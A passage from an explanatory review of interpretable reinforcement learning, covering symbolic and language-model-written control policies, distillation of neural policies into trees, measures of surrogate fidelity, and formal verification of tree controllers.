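This is the equation of a damped spring, so small deviations die out. If the first coefficient were −0.8 instead of −2, the acceleration would be 0.2θ − 0.5ω, and the pendulum would fall. The calculation covers only small deviations. Showing that larger ones also die out requires a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must keep decreasing.

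The controller also fits on almost any chip, since it stores two numbers and performs two multiplications and an addition. Adding memory need not make it much larger. *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming* (de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven, 2024) evolved formulas whose internal variables follow differential equations. Suppose a sensor gives a position x but no speed. A variable m that changes at the rate x − m lags behind the position, and at a steady speed the gap x − m settles at a value equal to that speed. The formula can use this gap to damp the motion. On a variety of control tasks, policies with memory performed comparably to neural policies, and they succeeded in experiments where formulas without memory did not.

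These advantages do not guarantee that a person can understand the formula. Dutta and colleagues also applied S-REINFORCE to a network that builds molecules by choosing among 45 symbols. Its input is a "fingerprint" of 1,024 bits that encodes the molecule's structure. One of the shorter formulas gives the logarithm of a symbol's probability, before normalisation, as

s₆₉₇ − cos(s₄₀₈) − cos(s₆₂₁) − s₉₃₆ − s₁₃₁ − cos(s₄₀₈)

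Each s is a bit, so its cosine is 1 when the bit is 0 and 0.54 when the bit is 1. The formula is therefore a simple points system:

−3 + s₆₉₇ + 0.92s₄₀₈ + 0.46s₆₂₁ − s₉₃₆ − s₁₃₁

A chemist cannot interpret even this form of the formula without knowing which chemical structures set those five bits, and there are 44 other formulas to read.

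## Having a language model write the policy

The searches described so far start out knowing nothing about the task, and try a rule only because the grammar allows it. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has learned from vast amounts of human text and code. It may therefore have a reasonable idea of how to play Pong before it sees any reward. Most methods that use one follow the same loop:

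1. Give the model a description of the task, the format of the observations and the list of actions.
2. Have it write a policy as code.
3. Run the code, and record the score and any errors, or a trace of what happened.
4. Send the code and the results back, and ask for a better version.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, and keep the best program.

In *Code to Control*, a language model revised a Pong program that moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stopped within 8 pixels of it. The trace showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late, so the model changed the target to the ball's height plus five times its vertical speed and narrowed the margin to 4 pixels. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game.

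Revising a program often fails to improve it. Over 360 Atari episodes, 72 per cent scored below the best earlier program in the same run, and 28 per cent scored more than a quarter lower than the episode just before. Many methods therefore keep a population of programs and ask the model to modify or combine the good ones. *EvoSignal* (2026), which evolves programs for traffic signals, traces this approach to the code-search systems FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Repeated revision matters on hard tasks. In *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas and Aregbede, 2026), which evolves control programs for household and robot-arm simulations, asking the model once without revision solved neither kind of task.

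### Writing a new policy or copying a network

In nearly all of this work, the language model writes a programmatic policy from scratch, without a neural policy as its teacher, so the result cannot explain a network. This is also true of a recent method in *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), whose name is misleading because the teacher is the language model, which passes on its general knowledge of control.

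To distil a trained network, a researcher would show the language model the network's recorded states and actions, ask for a program that chooses the same actions in those states, and score each attempt by how often its actions match the network's instead of by return. Showing it the network's parameters would be of little use. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that parameters are an unstructured description of a network's behaviour, and that many different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. They have agents write policies as source code so that a language model can read an opponent's policy and respond to it.

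Clear examples of a language model distilling a reinforcement learning network are hard to find. *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge* (2025) comes close. A language model writes the structure of a policy, and training then tunes the policy's parameters to imitate demonstrations. This would be distillation if the demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning network.

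A language model's prior knowledge helps it find a good policy, but may also lead it to write what a sensible agent would do and leave out the network's mistakes. Any test of a surrogate written this way should therefore include states where the network acts badly.

### Drafting programs for a search to improve

*Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* uses a language model only to draft the initial programs. The method, LLM-GS, produces programs for the grid robot Karel. Because Karel's small language is unfamiliar to most models, GPT-4 writes in a restricted form of Python, and a converter translates the result into Karel's language. On the snake task, this raised the share of valid programs from 30 to 99 per cent, but the best draft scored only 0.09 out of 1.

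Hill climbing then improves the drafts. The number of variants it tries at a time, k, grows from 32 to 2,048 as the search goes on:

log₂ k = (1 − r) × 5 + r × 11

Here r rises from 0 to 1, and k is 2⁸ = 256 when r is 0.5. A good draft may need only a small change, so the search starts narrow to save compute and widens if that fails.

The drafts helped most on DoorKey, the task of finding a key and then reaching a goal. GPT-4 recognised the two stages, and its drafts scored about 0.5 from the start, but they navigated poorly. Hill climbing fixed the navigation after trying about 500,000 programs, while earlier methods were mostly still near 0.5 after a million. Each program runs on 32 starting layouts, so even the faster search took about 16 million episodes. When GPT-4 revised the DoorKey programs by itself, its progress nearly stopped within two rounds, even when it was given traces of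 the robot's moves.

LLM-GS also solved all six of the easier Karel tasks, but the comparison included only other program searches. Carvalho and colleagues cite earlier evidence that neural reinforcement learning does badly in Karel, but Rajabpour and colleagues have since weakened that evidence by succeeding with small networks.

### Showing the model what went wrong

A language model can see from a score that a policy failed, but not why. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore also give the model images of the policy's behaviour, such as stacked frames from an episode. Their method, MLES, stores these images with each program, its score and a short statement of its idea. It prompts the model in four ways: to write a policy that works differently from the given programs, to build on what they have in common,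 to use the images to find a fault and correct the logic, or to use the images to adjust important constants. MLES keeps the best 16 programs after each round.

Hu and colleagues sent GPT-4o-mini 2,000 requests per run. They trained the neural networks on the same number of episodes as the language-model method used, 10,000 for the lunar lander and 8,000 for a car-racing game. A lander score above 1 means every landing succeeded, and a racing score of 100 means the car completed every track. The figures are averages over five runs.

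| Method | Lander, training | Lander, test | Racing, training | Racing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 1.017 | 0.508 | 79.8 | 71.7 |
| PPO network | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| Same search without pictures | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |

MLES performed about as well as PPO, and the pictures clearly helped in the racing game. But MLES started from a working program that already scored 0.629 on the lander, while the networks started from random weights. Without that program, GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.667 in training. The newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.013 without it and completed every training track in the racing game, so a better model largely made up for the lack of a starting program.

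Pictures also add a source of error. *REFLEX* (2026), which presents a later method of this kind, points out that when a revision fails, it is hard to tell whether the model misread the picture or wrote faulty code.

### Leaving the constants to a numerical search

Language models are better at choosing a formula than at guessing that a coefficient should be 9.4 rather than 6. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* therefore replaces every number in a program with an adjustable parameter. A simple evolutionary search makes 100 attempts to improve the parameters, and the resulting score determines whether the program is shown to the model again. The tuning adds little time because it runs on CPUs while the language model generates the next programs on GPUs.

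The language model was small, with 7 billion parameters. The table shows returns with and without tuning for equal running times. The maximum return is 1,000.

| Task | Without tuning | With tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 533 | 591 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Cheetah | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1, walking backward | 34 | 153 |

Tuning helped most on the robots with many joints. The study shows that tuning improves the search, but it does not compare the programs with deep reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether they can perform as well as neural networks.

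Separating structure from constants also makes a program easier to adapt. *Code to Control* wrote programs for the game Flappy Bird, then changed the physics. Without any changes, the programs kept the bird flying under stronger gravity, air drag and narrower gaps. In three of the five cases where a program failed, retuning its constants restored full survival without another call to the language model. Retuning did not work for reversed gravity, which requires different logic.

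### Results with the models of 2026

Zheng and colleagues ran ten recent language models on 27 control tasks in November 2026. Each model started from a weak program that averaged 0.204 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the ten models beat the PPO networks. The table shows some of the results.

| Policy writer | 16 continuous tasks | 11 discrete tasks | All tasks | Hours to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
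| Claude Opus 5 | 0.633 | 0.864 | 0.728 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.618 | 0.864 | 0.718 | 38.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.524 | 0.846 | 0.655 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.388 | 0.696 | 0.513 | 9.6 |
| PPO network | 0.603 | 0.733 | 0.656 | 5.1 |

The advantage over PPO is large on the discrete tasks and small on the continuous ones. Each network had one training run of at most a million steps, which is short for the harder simulated robots, so longer training might reverse the continuous result. With GLM-5.3 as the language model, the overall score ranged from 0.466 to 0.722 depending on the software that let the model run code and read files.

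In the median successful run, the first improvement accounted for 91 per cent of the total gain. Changes to a program's structure succeeded about as often as changes to its constants alone (33 and 35 per cent of attempts), but a typical successful structural change contributed 9.3 per cent of a run's gain, compared with 1.4 per cent for a successful change to constants alone.

Other 2026 studies find that language models do best where a task is easy to describe in words. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, tested Gemini 3 Pro in 19 environments. It matched or beat the best reinforcement learning method in 15 of them, usually with far less experience. It did worse on the MuJoCo robots, where a policy must set the torque at each joint, but did well with robot arms when it could command the position of the hand. The programs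 in *Code to Control* outscored PPO networks on three of six Atari games and lost on the other three. The PPO networks were trained for 20 million steps, while the programs mostly used fewer than 60,000. Those scores come from the best single episode in each run, so they may overstate how well the programs usually play.

Some of this success may come from memorization. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found that one program had reproduced a maze's layout from public documentation, so they switched to a new maze and added five randomly generated grid worlds. The model still matched the best networks on these tasks, although there were two grid worlds that neither could solve.

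### When the comments are wrong

Programs written by language models look readable because they have descriptive names and comments. Neither affects what the computer does, so both can be wrong without lowering the return. The tuned programs printed in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* contain several examples:

- The ball-in-cup program corrects the cup's horizontal position if the absolute distance to the ball is greater than −12.071. An absolute value is never negative, so the test is always true. A reader might take it for a rule that ignores small errors.
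- In the same program, the variable for the ball's position holds three numbers and the one for the cup's position holds five. Both objects move in a plane and have only two coordinates each.
- The cheetah program describes its input as eight positions followed by nine velocities, but its variable "vel" holds the fourth to sixth numbers, which are positions.
- The program for the four-legged robot has a branch for "a balanced stance" that runs only if the torso reading is between −0.825 and 0.825. An earlier branch already catches every reading below 1.131, so this one never runs.

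Numerical tuning probably caused some of these faults. It can move a threshold to a value where the test has no effect, and no later step corrects the comment. The programs still earned the returns in the table. They are also short enough for a careful reader to find the errors, which would be much harder in a program of several hundred lines.

Asking people whether they understand such code is therefore not enough to show that they do. In a study by Hu and colleagues, 20 computer science graduate students said they could follow the programs and found the comments particularly helpful, but the study did not test whether they could predict what the programs would do. A safer way to read a program is to remove the comments, rename the variables after the inputs they actually hold, and count how often each branch runs.

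A policy's behaviour can be hard to predict from its code, even when the code is accurate. In the random grid worlds, Gemini wrote programs that estimate how the grid works and then run a standard planning algorithm at every step. A programmer can understand the algorithm but can't tell which way the agent will turn without running it.

### Scoring readability by reconstruction

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) proposes the LINT score, which uses language models to measure how readable a programmatic policy is.

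1. One copy of the model reads a program and explains it in plain language, without going line by line.
2. A second copy checks the explanation for programming jargon, and asks for a new one if it finds any.
3. A third copy sees only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to write the program again. It gets five attempts, and the best one counts.
4. The score is the similarity in behaviour between the original and the reconstruction, averaged over a set of programs.

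If an explanation in ordinary words is enough to rebuild the program, the program presumably contains an idea that a reader can grasp. A neural network written out as code should fail this test, because a short explanation can't convey thousands of weights.

Bashir and colleagues tested the score on programs known to differ in readability. They first took ten simple C programs and, for each problem, a winning entry from a contest for deliberately unreadable code. GPT-4 reconstructed all ten simple programs and none of the contest entries. The researchers then lengthened policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game, by adding lines that don't change what the code does. The table shows how often the reconstructed policy chose the same action as the original.

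| Policies | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by program search | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| 10 written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The scores fall as expected, but high agreement is easy to reach in this game because many actions are workers collecting resources. A different policy picked at random from the first set agreed with the original 73.3 per cent of the time. With the most useless lines added, GPT-4's reconstructions were no closer to the original policy than a randomly picked one.

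The evidence shows that LINT detects deliberate clutter, but not that it ranks ordinary programs as people would. No people took part, and Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard. LINT may differ from human judgment because it can give a perfect score to a policy whose explanation would mislead a person, as happened in one of their examples. GPT-4 wrote that units in a MicroRTS policy stay idle if they cannot train a worker, but in the program they attack any enemy in range. The reconstruction nevertheless included the attack instruction and behaved identically to the original on every measure.

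The score also depends on the model's knowledge and abilities. A model may have more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner, and a stronger model than GPT-4 might reconstruct cluttered code easily, which would raise the scores without making the code clearer to people. Comparisons therefore need to use the same model throughout. Bashir and colleagues also warn against training a system to maximise LINT, because the explanations could turn into coded instructions for rebuilding the program.

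## Measuring how well the surrogate matches the network

The LINT score measures how often two programs choose the same action. Most distillation studies compare a surrogate with its teacher in the same way. This measure is easy to compute, but it depends on which states the researchers sample, and a surrogate can score well and still fail at the task.

### Four ways to compare two policies

Action agreement is a simple proportion:

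agreement = (sampled states where both policies choose the same action) / (all sampled states)

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, for example, measures it on 20,000 recorded pairs held out from training.

A teacher that outputs probabilities allows a finer comparison. The L1 distance between the two policies in state s is

distance(s) = Σ |teacher's probability of a − surrogate's probability of a|

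summed over all actions a. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 2 if the policies never choose the same action. Suppose the teacher goes left with probability 0.51 and right with probability 0.49. A surrogate with the two numbers swapped has a distance of only 0.04, but it prefers the other action and so counts as a disagreement. A surrogate that always goes left counts as an agreement, although its distance is 0.98. The distance is the better measure when the teacher randomises on purpose, as in games where a predictable player loses. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) distils strategies of this kind into trees and reports the L1 distance alongside the gap in expected value.

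A surrogate's continuous actions rarely match the network's exactly, so studies report the squared error or the share of variance explained. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) does this for a tree that replaces a network's continuous torque with a few fixed levels. Such a tree cannot reach zero error. If the levels are 0.2 apart and the network's torques spread evenly between them, the average squared error is at least 0.2²/12, or about 0.003. As with the hovering drone, the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest that some of their surrogates did badly on the double pendulum because small deviations in the action greatly affect its stability.

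Q-DAgger's loss, V(s) − Q(s, a), directly measures the value lost when the surrogate takes action a in state s instead of following the teacher. Added up over the states the surrogate visits, it gives the gap in expected return between the teacher and the surrogate. In practice, the loss is only as accurate as the teacher's Q-values.

Finally, return parity compares what the two policies earn. Many studies divide the surrogate's return by the teacher's, which misleads when returns can be negative. If the teacher averages −100 and the surrogate −200, the ratio is 200 per cent, although the surrogate is worse. It is safer to measure both from the return of a random policy:

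relative return = (surrogate − random) / (teacher − random)

### Whose states to sample

In the four-cell world, if the network acts like the tree that tests y, the tree that tests x agrees with it in two of the four cells. But over ten-step episodes, with each starting cell equally likely, they agree in only 7.5 per cent of the states visited, because an agent spends most of its time in the goal cell, where the two policies disagree.

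Which states to sample for the comparison depends on its purpose. States the network visits show how well the surrogate describes the network's normal behaviour. States the surrogate visits show whether it does what the network would do in the states its own actions lead to. A sample from the whole state space includes states that neither policy normally reaches, which matters if conditions may change.

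Dahlin and colleagues compared policies across the whole state space where they could. For CartPole, they divided each of the four features into ten steps, giving a grid of 10,000 states. The grid covers cart positions up to 2.4 from the centre, though every episode starts within 0.05 of it. They point out that good controllers may seldom visit many of these states, which could explain why the soft trees' agreement with the network had no obvious relation to their return.

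They also compared the policies' returns from a grid of starting states:

value error = √(average of (teacher's return from s − surrogate's return from s)²) / largest absolute return

This measure is return parity checked from many starting points, so it misses differences in behaviour that leave the return unchanged. On the mountain car task, it hardly varied with tree depth, and action agreement predicted average return better.

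A racing game played from pixels has too many possible states to cover with a grid, so Dahlin and colleagues measured agreement on held-out recordings. Besides trees, they tested kernel machines, which choose an action by comparing the current image with stored examples. Kernel machines that agreed with the network up to about 60 per cent of the time were essentially unusable as drivers. Those that matched the network's return agreed with it perfectly on the recordings.

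### Always choosing the commonest action

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to run a small simulated power grid by switching connections at substations, then distilled it into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3 per cent of test states. However, two of the 219 available actions dominated the network's choices, so a policy that ignores the state may come close to the same agreement.

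One leaf, however, covered 89.6 per cent of the samples and always chose the same reconfiguration of one substation. If the test states fall into the leaves in the same proportions, a policy that always chooses that action agrees with the network in at least 78.3 − 10.4 = 67.9 per cent of those states. The other 99 leaves then remove at most a third of the constant policy's disagreements with the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds do not report this baseline. They report that the tree's action was among the network's top three in 99.9 per cent of states, but this is easy to achieve when two actions dominate.

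*ReShap* reports a more extreme case, in which one of its three teachers took the same action throughout in two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner. The distilled tree was therefore a single leaf that agreed perfectly with the teacher, and *ReShap* rightly treats these results as uninformative.

One remedy is to balance the sample so that each action appears equally often. Dahlin and colleagues did this with their training data. If the test data were balanced too, a policy that always chose the same action would match the network only 33 per cent of the time on the mountain car task, which has three actions.

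### A chain where agreement picks the wrong policy

Bastani and colleagues constructed a chain of states to show how far agreement and return can diverge. Here is a version with 19 states and episodes of at most 30 steps:

```
  −9 ─── −8 ─── −7 ─── … ─── 0 ─── … ─── 8 ─── 9
 dead     │                start            29.5 points
 end      ↓
       30 points
```

The agent starts at 0 and moves left or right. At −8 it can also go down and collect 30 points. Reaching 9 earns 29.5 points in this example, and −9 is a dead end worth nothing. Taking an unavailable action, such as going down anywhere but −8, ends the episode. The teacher walks left to −8 and goes down.

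Suppose the only two surrogates available are "always go left" and "always go right".

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the teacher's 9 states | 89% | 0% |
| Agreement on the surrogate's own 10 states | 90% | 10% |
| Agreement on all 19 states | 89% | 5% |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |

The left-going policy copies the teacher until −8, where it enters the dead end. The right-going policy disagrees with the teacher everywhere except at 9, where going right is the only available action, and still earns 98 per cent of the teacher's return. Sampling different states does not help, since the left-going policy has the higher agreement in all three samples but earns nothing. With a chain ten times as long, its agreement would be about 99 per cent and its return would still be zero.

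The value lost ranks the two correctly. Going left at −8 loses all 30 points. Going right from 0 loses only 0.5, all of it in the step from 8 to 9, because up to 8 the teacher could still turn round and reach the better reward in time. These totals exactly equal the gaps in return.

VIPER's training weight would not have corrected the ranking, because it is calculated from the worst available action. Going down ends the episode in almost every state, so each of the right-going policy's nine harmless or nearly harmless disagreements would count as a loss of 30. Measurements of a finished surrogate should therefore use the value lost by the action it actually takes.

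Comparing full action probabilities has the same problem. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) constructs a case in which a bad policy exactly matches the teacher's probabilities in the sampled states, while a good policy differs slightly from them. The bad policy therefore scores better on every distance of the kind the paper considers, and a training procedure that minimises such a distance on those samples never moves away from the bad policy.

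### Rewarding agreement during extraction

The mismatch also appears in ordinary experiments. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, distilled networks that fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. With three soldiers on each side, the trees from DAgger and VIPER won almost the same share of battles, but DAgger's tree matched its teacher network more often.

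Liu and colleagues argue that existing methods favour return over faithful imitation, which is the wrong priority for an explanation. Their method, FIPE, scores experience by

return − η × (teacher's probability of the action − surrogate's probability)²

where a larger η puts more weight on fidelity. Teacher and surrogate share control while the method collects data. A new surrogate replaces the old one only if it has a higher score, and short test games rank a library of at most ten candidates.

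The table shows the percentage of battles won and, in brackets, the percentage agreement with the teacher. The last two rows show results for FIPE with models other than trees.

| Surrogate | Three soldiers a side | Eight soldiers a side |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 77.2 (71.7) | 22.8 (76.7) |
| VIPER, tree | 77.8 (66.0) | 0.7 (76.5) |
| FIPE, tree | 87.7 (89.3) | 24.0 (79.1) |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 94.4 (92.3) | 64.3 (77.4) |
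| FIPE, support vector machine | 86.2 (90.3) | 78.8 (76.9) |

In the smaller battle, FIPE's tree improved on both measures. In the larger one, all five surrogates agreed with their teacher in 76 to 80 per cent of states, but their win rates ranged from almost zero to nearly 80 per cent. VIPER's tree and the support vector machine differed by only 0.4 percentage points in agreement.

Liu and colleagues argue that the fidelity term should not reduce the return, but they assume that the surrogate approaches the teacher as the amount of data grows, which a small tree may be unable to do. They also average return and agreement into one score, so a good player that acts unlike its teacher can get the same score as a faithful copy that loses.

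### SILVER and *ReShap*

*From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) describes a method later named SILVER. The method starts from Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the network's output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known.

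1. Compute the Shapley values of all features in each recorded state.
2. Group the states into as many clusters as there are actions, putting states with similar Shapley values together.
3. For each pair of clusters, find a state about equally far from both centres.
4. Fit a formula to these states and use it as the boundary between the actions.

Li, Siddique and Cao report that the formulas preserved the networks' performance on two classic control tasks. But the method infers the actions from the clusters, and the network might not change its action where two clusters meet.

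Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, therefore run the network on each boundary state to get its action. They applied this version to Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, using 16 features that a neural network extracts from the screen. Ms. Pac-Man's nine actions give 36 pairs of clusters, so each surrogate for that game learned from only 36 states.

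Agreement was again a poor predictor of performance. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression agreed with its PPO teacher in 82.9 per cent of states but scored poorly. In RoadRunner, a tree scored higher than its deep Q-network despite agreeing with the network in only 54.7 per cent of states.

*ReShap*, whose authors include Qian and Zhao, drops the boundary states and fits surrogates to all the states the network visits in 1,000 episodes. It now uses Shapley values only to describe which features the network relies on. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of its teacher network's return.

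| Task and teacher | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, deep Q-network | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, deep Q-network | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar lander, deep Q-network | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

The linear regression fails because it predicts the action's number and rounds the result. On the lunar lander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so a prediction halfway between left and right fires the main engine.

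In the last row, the tree agreed with the network in 78.0 per cent of states and the logistic regression in 73.0 per cent, yet the logistic regression scored over four times as much. But the percentages exaggerate the difference in score, because the linear surrogate's figure of −1,471 per cent suggests that the teacher scored close to zero. If the linear surrogate averaged −500, for instance, the teacher would have averaged 34, the tree 16 and the logistic regression 67. A gap of about 50 points is modest on a task where individual landings can easily differ by 100.

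*ReShap* concludes that return should be the primary measure and agreement a secondary one. That order suits a surrogate that will replace the network, but not one meant to explain it.

### When the surrogate beats its teacher

The power-grid tree outperformed its network over 100 test episodes. It averaged a reward of 5,584, compared with 4,530 for the network, and kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes, compared with 37. The difference in reward is about three times its standard error, so the choice of episodes is unlikely to explain it.

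Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons for the tree's gain over the network. The network had not finished learning, and it still chose partly at random between actions with similar probabilities, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. The training data also contained only states in which at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit, so the tree did not use up its leaves on quiet periods. Making the network always take its most probable action would show how much of the gain came from removing the randomness.

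They also distilled the network into a random forest, in which 100 trees vote on the action. The forest agreed with the network in only 63.3 per cent of test states, fifteen points less than the single tree, but its return of 5,581 was almost exactly the same as the tree's.

A tree that earns a higher return than the network is good for deployment, since it also takes less compute to run and is easier to inspect, but the higher return is a warning sign if the tree is meant to explain the network. Two deterministic policies that choose the same action in every state they meet earn the same return under the same conditions, so a surrogate that earns more must act differently somewhere, in a way that affects the outcome. If the network samples its actions, the surrogate may match the most probable action every time but still leave out the bad choices the network makes when it samples. In both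 cases, the surrogate omits some of the network's mistakes, which are often what someone investigating the network most needs to find.

The power-grid tree also seems to use different information from the network. Its first tests check which busbar (a connection point inside a substation) a piece of equipment is attached to, whereas the network depended most on how heavily the lines were loaded. Operators who run the tree can rely on its tests to explain its decisions, but if they ran the network and used the tree to understand it, they would probably look at the wrong measurements.

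When a surrogate makes better decisions than the network it was distilled from, those decisions can reveal faults in the network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues adapt the LEGIBLE method, which takes a rule from the surrogate, transfers it to a related situation such as a mirror image, and overrides the network's decisions there with the rule. If the return rises, the network has a weakness in that situation.

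### What to report with a surrogate

An agreement figure is hard to interpret unless the paper reports which policy generated the states, how many there were, and whether the researchers filtered them. The power-grid figure, for example, covers only heavily loaded states from the teacher's own runs. Reporting agreement on both the teacher's and the surrogate's states is better still, because a large difference between the two suggests that the surrogate reaches states where it no longer imitates the teacher well.

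The figure also needs a trivial baseline, such as always choosing the most common action. A second useful baseline is a model of the same kind trained without the network, like the linear model that outperformed Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate.

Evaluations should report agreement in critical states separately and state the rule that decides which states are critical. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sampled states are critical and the surrogate disagrees with the teacher in 30 states, including 15 of the critical ones. Agreement is 97 per cent overall but 25 per cent in critical states. Even this measure can be too coarse, since in the chain a single disagreement at −8 loses everything. If reliable Q-values are available, the value lost in the worst disagreements is worth reporting too.

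Returns need a measure of uncertainty, such as the −154.05 ± 0.79 over 100 episodes that Dahlin and colleagues report for their mountain-car network. Running both policies from the same starting conditions makes the comparison more precise, and repeating the distillation shows whether one good tree was luck. An average return can also miss brief dangers. The power-grid tree briefly pushed a line more than 20 per cent above its limit in an episode that it completed.

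All these measurements should be repeated under changed conditions. With blocked sensors, the racing programs kept driving while the network they were distilled from crashed almost at once. This made them better replacements for the network, but their behaviour did not reveal how fragile it was. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that power-grid rules based on connections may generalise poorly if the same connections occur with different electrical loads. A direct test would hold the connections fixed, vary the loads, and record both the return and how often the tree and the network still choose the same action.

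## Proving properties of the surrogate, and what they say about the network

Even a very large test can miss a rare failure because it covers only sampled states, whereas a proof covers every state in a stated range. A decision tree takes one action in each region of the state space, so if the environment also follows a simple rule in each region, a computer can check that no starting state in that range leads to a failure.

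### From a tree to a search for violations

Suppose a trolley on a straight track must stay within 1 metre of a mark. Its position is x, and its tree has one test: if x is at most 0, roll 1 metre to the right; otherwise roll 1 metre to the left. The tree and the track together give two linear rules:

- if x ≤ 0, the next position is x + 1
- if x > 0, the next position is x − 1

The trolley starts within half a metre of the mark. A solver then searches for a starting position between −0.5 and 0.5 whose next position, according to the rules, is more than 1 metre from the mark. No such position exists, so the first step is safe. If the trolley rolled 1.2 metres at a time, the solver would find a counterexample such as −0.1, which leads to 1.1.

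Each additional step to be checked requires another copy of the rules. Over ten steps, a tree with 16 leaves allows 16¹⁰ (about a trillion) sequences of leaves. Solvers such as Z3 rule out many sequences at once, but long episodes remain difficult. An invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, can make it unnecessary to check every step. With 1-metre steps, every position from −1 to 1 leads to a position in the same range, so checking one step proves that a trolley starting there is safe forever.

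### What VIPER's proofs covered

Bastani and colleagues used this approach on a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a court 30 units wide and 20 high and a paddle 8 units long guards the bottom edge. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. To prove that it never loses, they used Z3 to check that a ball falling from the top half of the court is always moving upwards again within 40 steps. The same argument applies to the next fall, so the proof covers games of any length.

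Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the court, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. The researchers found two repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the faulty region, and the other made the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the controller never loses. Each check took just under five seconds.

The original network did not lose from the starting state in the counterexample, so distillation had introduced the fault. Someone who treated the tree as an explanation of the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network. Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had other faults.

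The proof also depends on the model of the game, in which there is no friction, bounces are perfectly elastic and the ball has a minimum vertical speed. A similar proof could not be attempted for the Atari version because no model of its dynamics was available.

Their cart-pole proof is much weaker. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to show that the pole stays up for the first ten steps of a 200-step episode if all four state variables start within 0.05 of zero. The proof also replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

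König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, showed that a ten-step proof can miss later failures. They selected three trees trained with VIPER's method and three trained with SYMPOL, all with nearly perfect returns on CartPole. All six passed the ten-step check, but none could be proved safe for 200 steps, and for one the proof reached only step 27. Two of the VIPER trees do fail, since the researchers found episodes in which they break the safety rule. One of these failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a start.

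The verifier starts with a box containing all the starting states. It cuts the box along the tree's thresholds, moves each piece forward by one step, and repeats. A moved piece is rarely a box, so the verifier draws a slightly larger box around it. A "safe" verdict is therefore a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. On CartPole, the number of pieces grows until the computer runs out of memory.

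König and colleagues also use the failures for training. They trace each failing box back several steps and start half of the new training episodes from there. On CartPole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 for the same retraining without the failing states. The average return fell from 496 to 423. On the mountain car, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start, compared with 46 without the failing states. The retrained trees came from SYMPOL and were trained without a teacher, but the method accepts any tree with single-feature tests.

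### Stability and robustness

A controller can keep a pole from falling without ever bringing it to rest. Stability is the stronger property that the system returns to its target from every state in some surrounding region. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity mentioned earlier. For the pendulum whose angular acceleration is −θ − 0.5ω, one such function is

V = θ² + 0.5θω + ω²

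It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change works out at about

−0.5(θ + 0.25ω)² − 0.47ω²

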